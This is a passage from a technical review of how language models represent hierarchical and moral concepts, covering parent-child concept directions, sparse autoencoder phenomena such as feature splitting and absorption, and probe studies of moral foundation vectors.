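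A cosine of 0.72 between parent and child means that the parent's direction accounts for 0.72², or 0.52, of the child's squared length. The offset accounts for the other 0.48. Since the offsets of two siblings have a cosine of −0.30, the siblings themselves should have a cosine of about 0.52 − 0.48 × 0.30, or 0.37. This fits the finding that siblings were positively related, but less so than parent and child. But if a parent's average includes its children's members, part of the −0.30 results from how the offsets are calculated, because differences from an average cancel out.

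Many things have names longer than one token, such as Lionel Messi, who is a soccer player and therefore an athlete. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four language models. It fitted a linear map from a child's activation at one layer to its parent's activation at a later layer, then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". For places, it fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. It did not test for right angles.

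In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent 75% of the time. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the model prefer the new parent 56% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random directions. Changing the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also changed its predicted region from Western Asia to Northern Africa and its continent from Asia to Africa, as expected if Morocco's direction contains Africa's. But such edits often failed. In a test on places that required all three levels to change, the edits succeeded 30% of the time for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent.

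Sakata and colleagues also tried using the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's direction. This average picked out the right parent only 40% of the time and changed the model's preference 16% of the time. So even if the average is geometrically close to the parent, it can be a poor substitute for the direction that affects the model's answer. Maps fitted in one domain often steered poorly in another, so results for places or animals may not hold for kinds of conduct.

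### The same geometry from word co-occurrence

Park and colleagues derive the right angles from what a concept vector ought to do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive nearly the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. Their theory is about word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors. In an idealized version of it, the dot product of two word vectors measures how much more often the words co-occur than chance would predict. They found that this quantity falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve is

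f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps.

Four of the words at the bottom of that tree are bird and fish, which are animals, and flower and tree, which are plants. Each word has a dot product of 1.97 with itself, 0.17 with its sibling two steps away and 0.01 with each word on the other branch, four steps away. The main patterns in the table of dot products for these four words are its eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues measure how strong they are. The pattern common to all four words has an eigenvalue of 2.16, the contrast between plants and animals 2.11, and the contrasts within each pair 1.80. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading splits follow this order, from broad to fine, in any full binary tree if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

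The right angle comes from symmetry. The average of the bird and fish vectors has a dot product with their difference of

½(bird + fish) · (bird − fish) = ½(‖bird‖² − ‖fish‖²)

which is zero because the two vectors are equally long. No one had to require that "animal" leave the odds between birds and fish alone. Real trees and real text are less symmetrical. When Nava and Wyart estimated category vectors the way Park and colleagues did, the steps were close to right angles with the parents but not exactly there, even in the noise-free theory. Gemma's output vectors showed a similar pattern. A model therefore doesn't need exactly orthogonal concept directions to produce the measurements above.

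The broad-to-fine order also appeared in trees of words about cognition, which are closer to evaluative words than animals are. However, the study excluded ambiguous words, and evaluative words such as "kind" and "right" have several meanings.

The co-occurrence account suggests that the directions for evaluative concepts such as honesty and kindness could share a component because people write about them in the same passages, whether or not the model treats them as forms of goodness.

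### Why a parent looks like the sum of its children

The parent-plus-offset account is a version of the shared-component model in which the parent is the shared component. Averaging the children therefore tends to cancel their offsets and leave the parent. In the two-dimensional example, the average of mammal (1, 1) and bird (1, −1) is the animal vector, (1, 0).

Offsets of the size that Shang and colleagues measured cancel quickly as children are added. If the offsets were unrelated to one another, the shared-component formula with c = 0.52 would give an explained share of 0.87 for six children and 0.96 for twenty. If the offsets had cosines of −0.30 with one another, the share would be 0.98 with only four children. "Animal" would therefore pass a test for being a weighted sum of "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile", even though it is a part of each of them.

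The average of the three unrelated words can also be mistaken for a component they share, since (1, 0, 0) equals the average plus an offset at right angles to it. Adding more children helps distinguish the two cases. For k unrelated children of equal length, each child's cosine with their average is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two children and 0.32 for ten. If the children share a component, the cosine levels off above zero instead. The measured 0.72 is hard to explain without a shared component unless most of the parents had only about two children.

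### Subtypes and aspects

"Dog" is a subtype of "animal" because every dog is an animal. Honesty is at most an aspect of harmlessness, something that often counts towards it. Someone can give honest instructions for making a poison, and a lie that protects a surprise party harms nobody. Park and colleagues make a similar distinction among animals, which can be divided by whether they live in a house or in water, or by whether they are mammals or birds. Neither division falls under the other. The parent-plus-offset account covers only subtypes. For concepts that can vary independently of each other, it predicts directions at right angles.

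Aspects can still make up a broad concept. Suppose honesty is (1, 0), care is (0, 1), and a reply counts as harmless only if it has both. If all four combinations are equally common, the harmless replies have the mean (1, 1) and the other three kinds have the mean (1/3, 1/3). The difference in means is (2/3, 2/3), which weights honesty and care equally. Its cosine with each trait is 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 between child and parent categories, so the cosine between a trait and the broad concept doesn't distinguish an aspect from a subtype. The cosine between the traits is more useful, since it is 0 here and would be about 0.37 for typical siblings. Real traits will often fall in between, because honest replies also tend to show care.

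Some evaluative concepts do have subtypes. Forging a signature and lying about one's age are both forms of dishonesty, and murder is wrong by definition. Theft is nearly a subtype of wrongdoing, but taking a stranger's boat to save someone from drowning is arguably not wrong. A list of candidate traits can easily mix subtypes with aspects, and a single figure for the share of the broad concept they explain would then combine two different relations. It would help to check first, for each candidate, whether conduct can have the trait without having the broad quality.

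The usual way of extracting evaluative directions also differs from the animal case. A direction for honesty normally contrasts honest examples with dishonest ones, which removes whatever the two have in common, such as being ways of making a statement. Mammal minus bird likewise removes their parent category, leaving (0, 2), which has no "animal" component. If contrasts for honesty, care and fairness still overlap, the overlap comes from a difference between the two sides of each contrast, which could be approval or something else, such as politeness, rather than from a category that both sides belong to.

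Evaluative concepts are also more abstract than concepts like "dog". Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in prompts that drew attention to feelings, typical situations and other aspects of a concept, and measured how each word's activation shifted from its activation in a neutral prompt. More abstract words tended to shift in directions further from the typical one. The correlations between concreteness and this deviation were modest, ranging from −0.21 to −0.41 across four models and three depths, but they suggest that "honest" is harder to summarize with a single vector than "dog".

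## What sparse autoencoders show about parts and wholes

To extract a direction for harmlessness or for mammals, a researcher has to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a language model's activations, without anyone choosing the concepts, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. Which entries it learns depends on the size of the dictionary and on how many entries it can use at once. So if a dictionary had an entry for harmlessness and none for honesty or care, or the other way round, that might not show which concepts are basic to the model.

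### How an SAE works

An SAE first passes the activation x through an encoder:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

The matrix W has one row for each dictionary entry, or latent, b is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f lists how strongly each latent is active. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b′

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, m is the number of latents and b′ is another constant vector. The formula has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions in place of concept vectors. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

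‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, such as the number of active latents or the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input.

Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, but nothing in the loss requires a latent to have a clear meaning. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that only the reconstruction term is tied to the language model, while sparsity is a proxy for interpretability. Most of the difficulties below come from relying on that proxy.

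### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of characters. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents responded to base64. One preferred letters, one preferred digits, and the third responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, many more responded to base64. This replacement of a broad latent by several narrower ones is called feature splitting.

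The narrower latents reflected real differences in the model's predictions. The tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit latent gave digits much less support as the next token than the letter latent did. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose favoured continuations such as "denominator", and a narrower latent for machine-learning prose favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

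Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that small dictionaries return a coarser summary of them. They found that latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries do not refine smaller ones in a simple tree.

Base64 splits into subtypes, with each narrower latent covering some of the strings. A latent for harmful requests could likewise split into latents for weapons, fraud and so on. This split would not show that harmlessness is a sum of honesty and care, because those are aspects that one reply can have at the same time.

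### Absorption

When a broad latent splits cleanly, the narrower latents together cover everything it did. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a less clean outcome, in which the broad latent remains but stops responding to some of its cases. The main example is a latent in an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B that responds to words starting with S. It does not respond to the word "short", for which the SAE has a separate latent.

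The sparsity penalty explains why. Let w₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and w₂ its direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short", and suppose the two are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "short" contains w₁ + w₂. An SAE with one latent for each direction must activate both. If the "short" latent has the direction w₁ + w₂ instead, the SAE can switch off the "starts with S" latent and still reconstruct the activation exactly. This halves the penalty if it counts active latents. If the penalty adds up the latents' strengths and decoder directions have length 1, it falls from 1 + 1 = 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

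To test this explanation, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent was inactive whenever the child was present, and the child's latent included the parent's direction as well as its own.

They also checked that the "short" latent carried the spelling information in Gemma. Its cosine with a probe for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Deleting the latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but deleting everything except its component along the probe direction had no significant effect.

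Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the highest average rates, about 0.35, in wide and very sparse dictionaries. The metric probably undercounts absorption because it only includes cases where a single absorbing latent has a much larger effect than any other. It also uses a trained probe to define what the latent should detect, and the probe may not match the model's own concept.

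A latent for dishonesty could likewise fail to activate on forged signatures because a "forgery" latent already includes the dishonesty direction. Chanin and colleagues warn that this may make latents unreliable detectors of bias or deception. Absorption also changes the cosines between latents. Suppose the model stores wrongness as w₁ and what is distinctive about murder and theft as w₂ and w₃, all of equal length and at right angles. If the SAE keeps a separate latent for wrongness, its "murder" and "theft" latents are w₂ and w₃, with a cosine of 0. If they absorb wrongness, they become w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃, with a cosine of 0.5. The same activations can therefore produce narrow latents with or without a shared component.

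### Blue squares and compound latents

The sparsity penalty can also create latents for combinations of independent concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, but the larger one has a lower loss because it activates fewer latents, even though it has no latent for "blue" or "square".

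If replies that are both honest and caring are common in the training text, a sparse autoencoder with enough latents may learn a single latent for the combination. That latent might only reflect how often the two traits appear together. Labeling it "harmless" would therefore not be enough to show that the model has a harmlessness concept made up of honesty and care.

### Stitching dictionaries together

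Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs to find out what larger SAEs add. They used eight SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs for the larger model Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the larger of two SAEs, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma.

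Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, but adding one of the others usually made them worse because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Those latents had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead. By adding the novel latents and swapping the rest in groups, the researchers could gradually turn one SAE into the next larger one, and on average the reconstruction improved along the way.

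When the SAE grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger dictionary (43%) were novel. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. So a larger dictionary can add information that a smaller one lacked, as well as dividing up what it already had. If a small SAE had no latent for non-manipulation, that would be poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

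Some of the latents that were not novel each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". This is the reverse of feature splitting, where several narrow latents resemble one broad one.

### Breaking latents into meta-latents

If large dictionaries contain compounds, it should be possible to break them into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder direction.

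Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents that included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The latent for Android, the operating system, combined mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The parts therefore include spelling and loose associations as well as meaning.

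On average the meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, with about four used per direction. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, though a trained dictionary would do somewhat better than a random one. The decompositions do far better than chance, but the remaining 45% of the variance could be content specific to each latent, contributions from smaller meta-latents that the budget excluded, or noise.

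The researchers also tested whether the labels were informative. They gave a language model the labels of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test was slightly too easy because the correct latent had helped to define those labels, but meta-latents were active on about 85 latents on average, so one latent's influence should be small.

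The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and replacing them with the ordinary SAE's latents made reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in a large SAE are therefore approximately sums of latents that a small SAE learns directly from the model's activations.

However, "Einstein" is narrower than any of its parts, since only one of the many famous scientists is Einstein. The result fits the view that honesty is general goodness plus something about truth at least as well as it fits the view that harmlessness is honesty plus care. It supports the second view only if "harmless" means having several good traits together, since that combination is also narrower than each trait. It provides little evidence about a concept like "harmful", which covers many separate kinds of conduct.

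In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to prevent compounds by penalizing an SAE during training whenever a meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder directions. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the study's measure of blending between latents by only 7.5%.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries of different sizes are less arbitrary than these results suggest. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and prove that, under certain conditions, there is a single set of basic, or "atomic", features.

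The conditions are strict. Every activation must be a sum of at most K feature directions, with no remainder and no negative strengths. The directions must be different enough that the strengths can be worked out from the activation, which is guaranteed if no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels out. Every set of K features must also occur together in the inputs, at strengths varied enough not to fall into a few special patterns. Then any other dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must be the same dictionary in a different order, unless it is inefficient. A smaller dictionary, for instance, would sometimes need at least twice as many features to describe an input.

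Intuitively, compounds are inefficient when their parts also occur separately. Suppose someone always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they would have to say "sidewalktree" and then "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be better.

Real SAEs have far fewer latents than a model has features, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common atomic features first, and more of them as the dictionary grows. The proof guarantees recovery of only a small number of features relative to the dictionary size, but SAEs recovered far more in simulations.

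They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched between pairs of SAEs, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

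This is consistent with the meta-SAE result. An SAE with 49,152 latents can retain most of the directions from a much smaller one and still fill the rest of its dictionary with compounds. A direction that persists across sizes can also be a compound itself, if that compound is useful at every size.

### Parents that disappear and return

The theory also predicts that a broad latent that disappears through splitting will reappear in a large enough SAE. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with one latent for these features will learn mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With two latents, it will learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent will respond to every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

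Peng and colleagues found this pattern in latents for words beginning with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the figures below show the share of cases in which the best "a" latent was active.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, separate latents covered most cases of "ab", "ap" and "as" instead of the general latent, and each contained part of the general "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the general latent covered nearly all cases again. The narrow latents also overlapped less, as the median cosine between latents for different "a" beginnings fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

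The largest SAEs could also use 128 latents at a time, while the smallest could use only 32. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 too, the dip disappeared. Much of what looks like a broad concept breaking into parts may therefore come from too tight a limit on active latents.

The uniqueness theorem is less helpful for subtypes than it first appears. If every murder is wrong, no input contains the murder feature without the wrongness feature, so the richness condition fails. For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, which recovers the inputs on which each feature is active but not its direction. For example, let wrongness be (1, 0) and the additional content of murder (0, 1), so that a murder has the activation (1, 1). This can be written in several ways:

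(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(1, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1)

(1, 1) = 0 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1)

The cosine between the wrongness and murder directions is 0 in the first line, −0.71 in the second and 0.71 in the third. The third line is absorption, which the theory excludes by allowing the child feature to be stronger than the parent on some inputs. On those inputs, absorption would require a negative strength for the parent. The first two lines remain equally good. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't determine the angle between a broad concept and its subtypes, and that angle affects how much of the broad direction the subtypes explain.

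The evidence also comes from embedding models, not from the residual streams of models that generate text. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. The hierarchies they checked covered spelling, geography and species, but not evaluative concepts.

### When one broad latent is cheaper than several narrow ones

An SAE can also merge several narrow concepts into one broad latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *HiPACE* when this is worthwhile. They also call this absorption, but the broad latent replaces the narrow ones, which is the opposite of what happens to "starts with S".

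Let v be a parent direction of length 1, and let each child be v + αrᵢ, where the r's are distinctive directions of length 1, at right angles to v and to one another. If k children are active at once, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their distinctive directions. An SAE with one latent for each child reconstructs it exactly and pays a penalty of λk. An SAE with only the parent latent pays λ but misses the distinctive directions, for an error of α²k. The single parent latent is cheaper when

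λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If only one child is ever active, the parent latent is never cheaper. The more children are active together, the lower the threshold.

This is the shared-component model again, with a cosine of c = 1/(1 + α²) between children. The threshold is (1 − c)k/(k − 1) times a child's squared length. Six traits that are all active at once and have cosines of 0.26 (the average reported for six moral directions in a small model) would merge only if the penalty for each active latent exceeded 0.89 times a trait's squared length. With cosines of 0.9, the figure would be 0.12. An SAE is therefore more likely to learn a single "good reply" latent if good traits overlap strongly and usually appear together, and it can do so even when the model represents every trait separately.

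The formula matched simulated data in all 30 settings tested, which mostly confirms the arithmetic. SAEs trained on such data came close to the predicted transition in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is more mixed. A preregistered test on word families such as fruit gave a correlation of +0.41, where the theory predicted a clearly negative one, and the researchers traced the failure to differences in family size. They then developed another measure and fixed it before applying it to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. But adding the parent direction changed the model's output by the same amount as adding a child direction, so the experiment could not separate the parent's effect from its children's.

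### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

Several newer designs are meant to keep both broad and narrow latents. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents in nested groups. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, the two smallest groups have to do so together, and so on. The first group therefore has to keep broad latents such as "punctuation mark", and later groups can add latents for commas and question marks. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this design reduces splitting, absorption and compounds, but the latents still vary between training runs. When they repeatedly retrained a 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma and kept only the latents most useful for predicting the next word, a core of 197 latents remained.

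*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each narrow latent to a parent and allows it to be active only when its parent is. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs both showed less splitting and absorption than an ordinary SAE. A third hierarchical design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, did worse than the ordinary one on both measures.

The study also shows that it is easy to find a false hierarchy. Researchers often treat one latent as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. By that standard, a latent for times of day was the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on them. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, and it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. A latent for polite, well-formed prose could look like the parent of latents for honesty and kindness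 in the same way.

Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to agree with a probe for the child concept. This test rules out the false pairs above, but approval and politeness could both pass it if the honest examples were also polite. An SAE trained to organize its latents as a tree will always contain some tree, so finding one is weak evidence that the language model uses it.

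### Which grain the model uses

Researchers have looked for SAE latents for the moral foundations, unsafe requests and misaligned personas. Finding one shows that the activations contain information about the concept. Whether the latent is broad or narrow depends partly on the SAE's settings. One SAE might have a single latent for wrongdoing while another has separate latents for murder, theft and fraud, even though both reconstruct the same activations well. Feature splitting like this shows that SAEs can describe a broad concept at several levels of detail, but not which level the model uses.

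A concept may also have no exact match among the latents, at any level of detail. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both human concepts and latents as sets of examples, and show that one concept can correspond to several latents and one latent to several concepts. They prove that a group of standard latents that must all be active can pick out a concept exactly only if no other examples lie in the region between the concept's members. Suppose that taking a boat to save a drowning person lies between two clear cases of theft in activation space. Then no such group can pick out both thefts without also picking out the rescue, however finely the dictionary splits.

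A useful first step with an evaluative latent is to vary the SAE's size while keeping the number of active latents fixed. If "wrongdoing" disappears only when few latents can be active, its disappearance is weak evidence about the model. The deletion experiment on "short" better shows what the model uses. A similar experiment could remove the wrongness direction from a "murder" latent, then delete the remainder while the model judges a murder. If the deletion no longer affects the verdict, the model was relying on general wrongness. If it still does, the content specific to murder matters too.

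## Moral wrongness, the moral foundations and moral dilemmas

Psychologists disagree about whether moral wrongness is one quality or several. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people judge conduct by several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality holds that these concerns largely reduce to the perception that somebody is being harmed. On that view, burning a flag seems wrong because people feel that it hurts the nation or its members. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, note that the evidence from people falls between the two theories, because studies often find several dimensions of moral judgement that are correlated with each other.

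Moral Foundations Theory suggests that a language model would have a separate direction for each foundation. These directions would form two clusters, one for the foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and one for those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The harm theory suggests that every foundation's direction has a large component along a single harm direction, which is a version of the shared-component answer. Wrongness could be a weighted sum of the foundations only if they are distinct. Even then it might not be, because wrongness could have content of its own.

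The experiments below measure how the foundation directions relate to one another, and whether two foundations combine additively when a dilemma involves both. None of them extracts a direction for moral wrongness and breaks it down into foundations.

### Foundation vectors in 14 models

Yu and colleagues studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with a version of each trained to follow instructions. They started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of one-sentence scenarios such as a boy laughing at an amputee on the subway. They left out the liberty foundation and had GPT-5-mini write more vignettes until each of the other five had about 200. Another set described breaches of social norms, which are unconventional but not immoral. For each foundation, they took the mean activation at the last token of its vignettes and subtracted the mean for a comparison set,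 either the other foundations or the social norms.

They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher along its vector than non-moral posts did, but the differences were modest. In the median base model, a random authority post outscored a random non-moral post 61% of the time, and a random loyalty post did so 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers also picked the best layer for each combination only from layers where the foundation posts scored higher. This makes the result look stronger than it is, because in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B they did not score higher at 33% of layers.

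Yu and colleagues argue that this separability favours several foundations over a single dimension of harm. But a model can separate almost any subjects it can tell apart. If all wrongs were harms, the model could still distinguish harm to a friend from harm to an institution, and the vectors would still sort the posts. The foundation directions would count against the harm theory only if they had no large common part, and separability doesn't show that.

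The steering test used a questionnaire in which the model rates statements about each foundation from 1 to 5. The researchers added each vector at seven strengths, from -20% to 20% of the typical activation length, and looked for a layer where the score for the matching foundation rose in a nearly straight line as the strength increased. They found one in 68 of 70 cases.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A small push along almost any direction will change a score roughly in proportion to the size of the push, and a random direction should raise the score at about half of the layers. With dozens of layers to choose from, many random directions might also pass the steering test, which did not include any for comparison. A second experiment is more convincing because it used a layer already chosen with the first questionnaire. Adding a vector for care minus authority shifted answers on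 Shalom Schwartz's basic values questionnaire in the predicted direction in 76% of cases.

### Are the foundations composed of smaller features?

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the foundations are "composed of more interpretable, atomic features". They base this on SAEs for four of the models. For each foundation, they selected the ten latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to the foundation's vector. GPT-5.1 described the texts on which each latent was most active, and people checked the descriptions.

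Some of the latents fit their foundation well. The care latents in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B include separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. Others are only loosely related to morality. One of Llama's fairness latents responds to discussions of the strength of a study's evidence, and one of the care latents in a Qwen model responds to descriptions of low-calorie, nutritious food. No latent received a confident loyalty label. Many of the latents, such as the one for healthy food, look more like subjects that come up in texts about a foundation than parts of the foundation.

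The researchers chose the latents for their resemblance to the vector, so some overlap was inevitable. Even among 131,072 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the ten closest to any given vector would have cosines of about 0.06 with it and would together explain about 4% of it. The latents in the Llama models had clearly higher cosines than a random baseline. But the study doesn't report how much of the vector the latents together explain, which is necessary to support the claim about composition.

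The strongest evidence for the claim comes from steering with the sum of the ten decoder directions, rescaled to length 1. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, this sum had a larger effect than the foundation's own vector. A line fitted to the 20 cases had a slope of 2.57.

A larger effect doesn't require a large explained share. Let v be the foundation's vector, p the rescaled sum of latents and c the cosine between them. Then

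v = c p + r

where r is at right angles to p. If r has no effect on the questionnaire, p steers 1/c times as strongly as v, because none of its length is wasted. An effect 2.57 times as large would need a c of only 0.39, which is an explained share of 0.15. So the ten latents could reproduce all of the vector's effect on the questionnaire while leaving out 85% of the vector. The sum could also contain something that v lacks. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, steering with it cost up to 3.5 percentage points on a general knowledge test, while steering with v at the same strengths cost at most 0.6.

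### What the foundation directions share

Reblitz-Richardson instead compared each of six foundations with neutral text. For each foundation, he used 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. He trained one probe per foundation on 32 of the pairs, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, a base model with 2,048 dimensions.

Every pair of directions had a positive cosine. At the seventh layer, the values ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority and averaged 0.26, the value used as an example in the toy models. A 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, had averages between 0.19 and 0.29. The average cosine rose early in training, from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the model seems to first learn something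 the foundations share and then partly separate them.

The two clusters that Moral Foundations Theory predicts did not appear. This is weak evidence against them, because six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, and even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.10. Still, the predicted split never ranked above fourth of the ten at any layer. Yu and colleagues didn't find the clusters either. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were close together in both studies, but sanctity was usually far from all the other foundations in the first study and often paired with care in the second.

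The published cosines don't suggest that harm is what the six moral foundation directions have in common. If it were, the care/harm direction should be the closest to the others, since it would be nearly pure harm. But at the seventh layer, care has the lowest average cosine with the other five foundations, at 0.23, while loyalty and authority have the highest, at 0.29. Care is also lowest at the first and last layers. The differences are small, and a probe for care may pick up details such as injuries that have little to do with perceived harm in general.

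In his study of refusal, Reblitz-Richardson built a harm direction from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. By his measure, only 0.18 of it lay within the span of the moral directions in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.04 by chance. The overlap was larger in OLMo-3, at 0.46. The low overlap in GPT-OSS-20B is only a weak objection to the harm theory, because a harmful request is one that a model perhaps shouldn't answer, which is different from an act with a victim.

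### Is the shared part moral?

A positive cosine could be an artifact of the method, but Reblitz-Richardson's controls with non-moral concepts make that unlikely. The non-moral concepts had an average cosine of 0.013 when each sentence was paired with its own neutral sentence, as the moral sentences were, and 0.53 when all the concepts shared a single pool of neutral sentences.

The comparison with 0.013 is limited, however, because tense and topic are unrelated and there was no reason to expect them to share a direction. Six sports would be a fairer comparison for six kinds of moral concern. If directions for sports such as tennis, rowing and boxing, each contrasted with matched sentences about something else, also had cosines of about 0.26, the result for the moral foundations would show only that they are related subjects.

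Emotional charge is a more serious alternative explanation. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more upsetting than sentences about shopping, even when they are matched for length and topic. The six non-moral concepts include sentiment, but a single emotional direction can't show whether emotional directions resemble one another. Testing that would require a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, such as grief, fear of heights and delight, each paired with its own neutral sentences, and this set is missing.

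Yu and colleagues checked the sentiment of their vignettes with a program that scores text as positive or negative. The loyalty vignettes were slightly positive on average and the authority vignettes slightly negative, so their vectors probably don't all reflect one negative tone. But the score doesn't measure how emotional a text is, and both a rescue and an assault are emotional.

The common part might also be evaluation in general. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral value apart from grammatical and economic value. They wrote 68 sentences describing 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, each with four levels of grammatical error. A second set of 68 placed objects of varying price in the background, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. People kept these kinds of value apart, and their ratings of morality and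 grammar had a correlation of 0.05.

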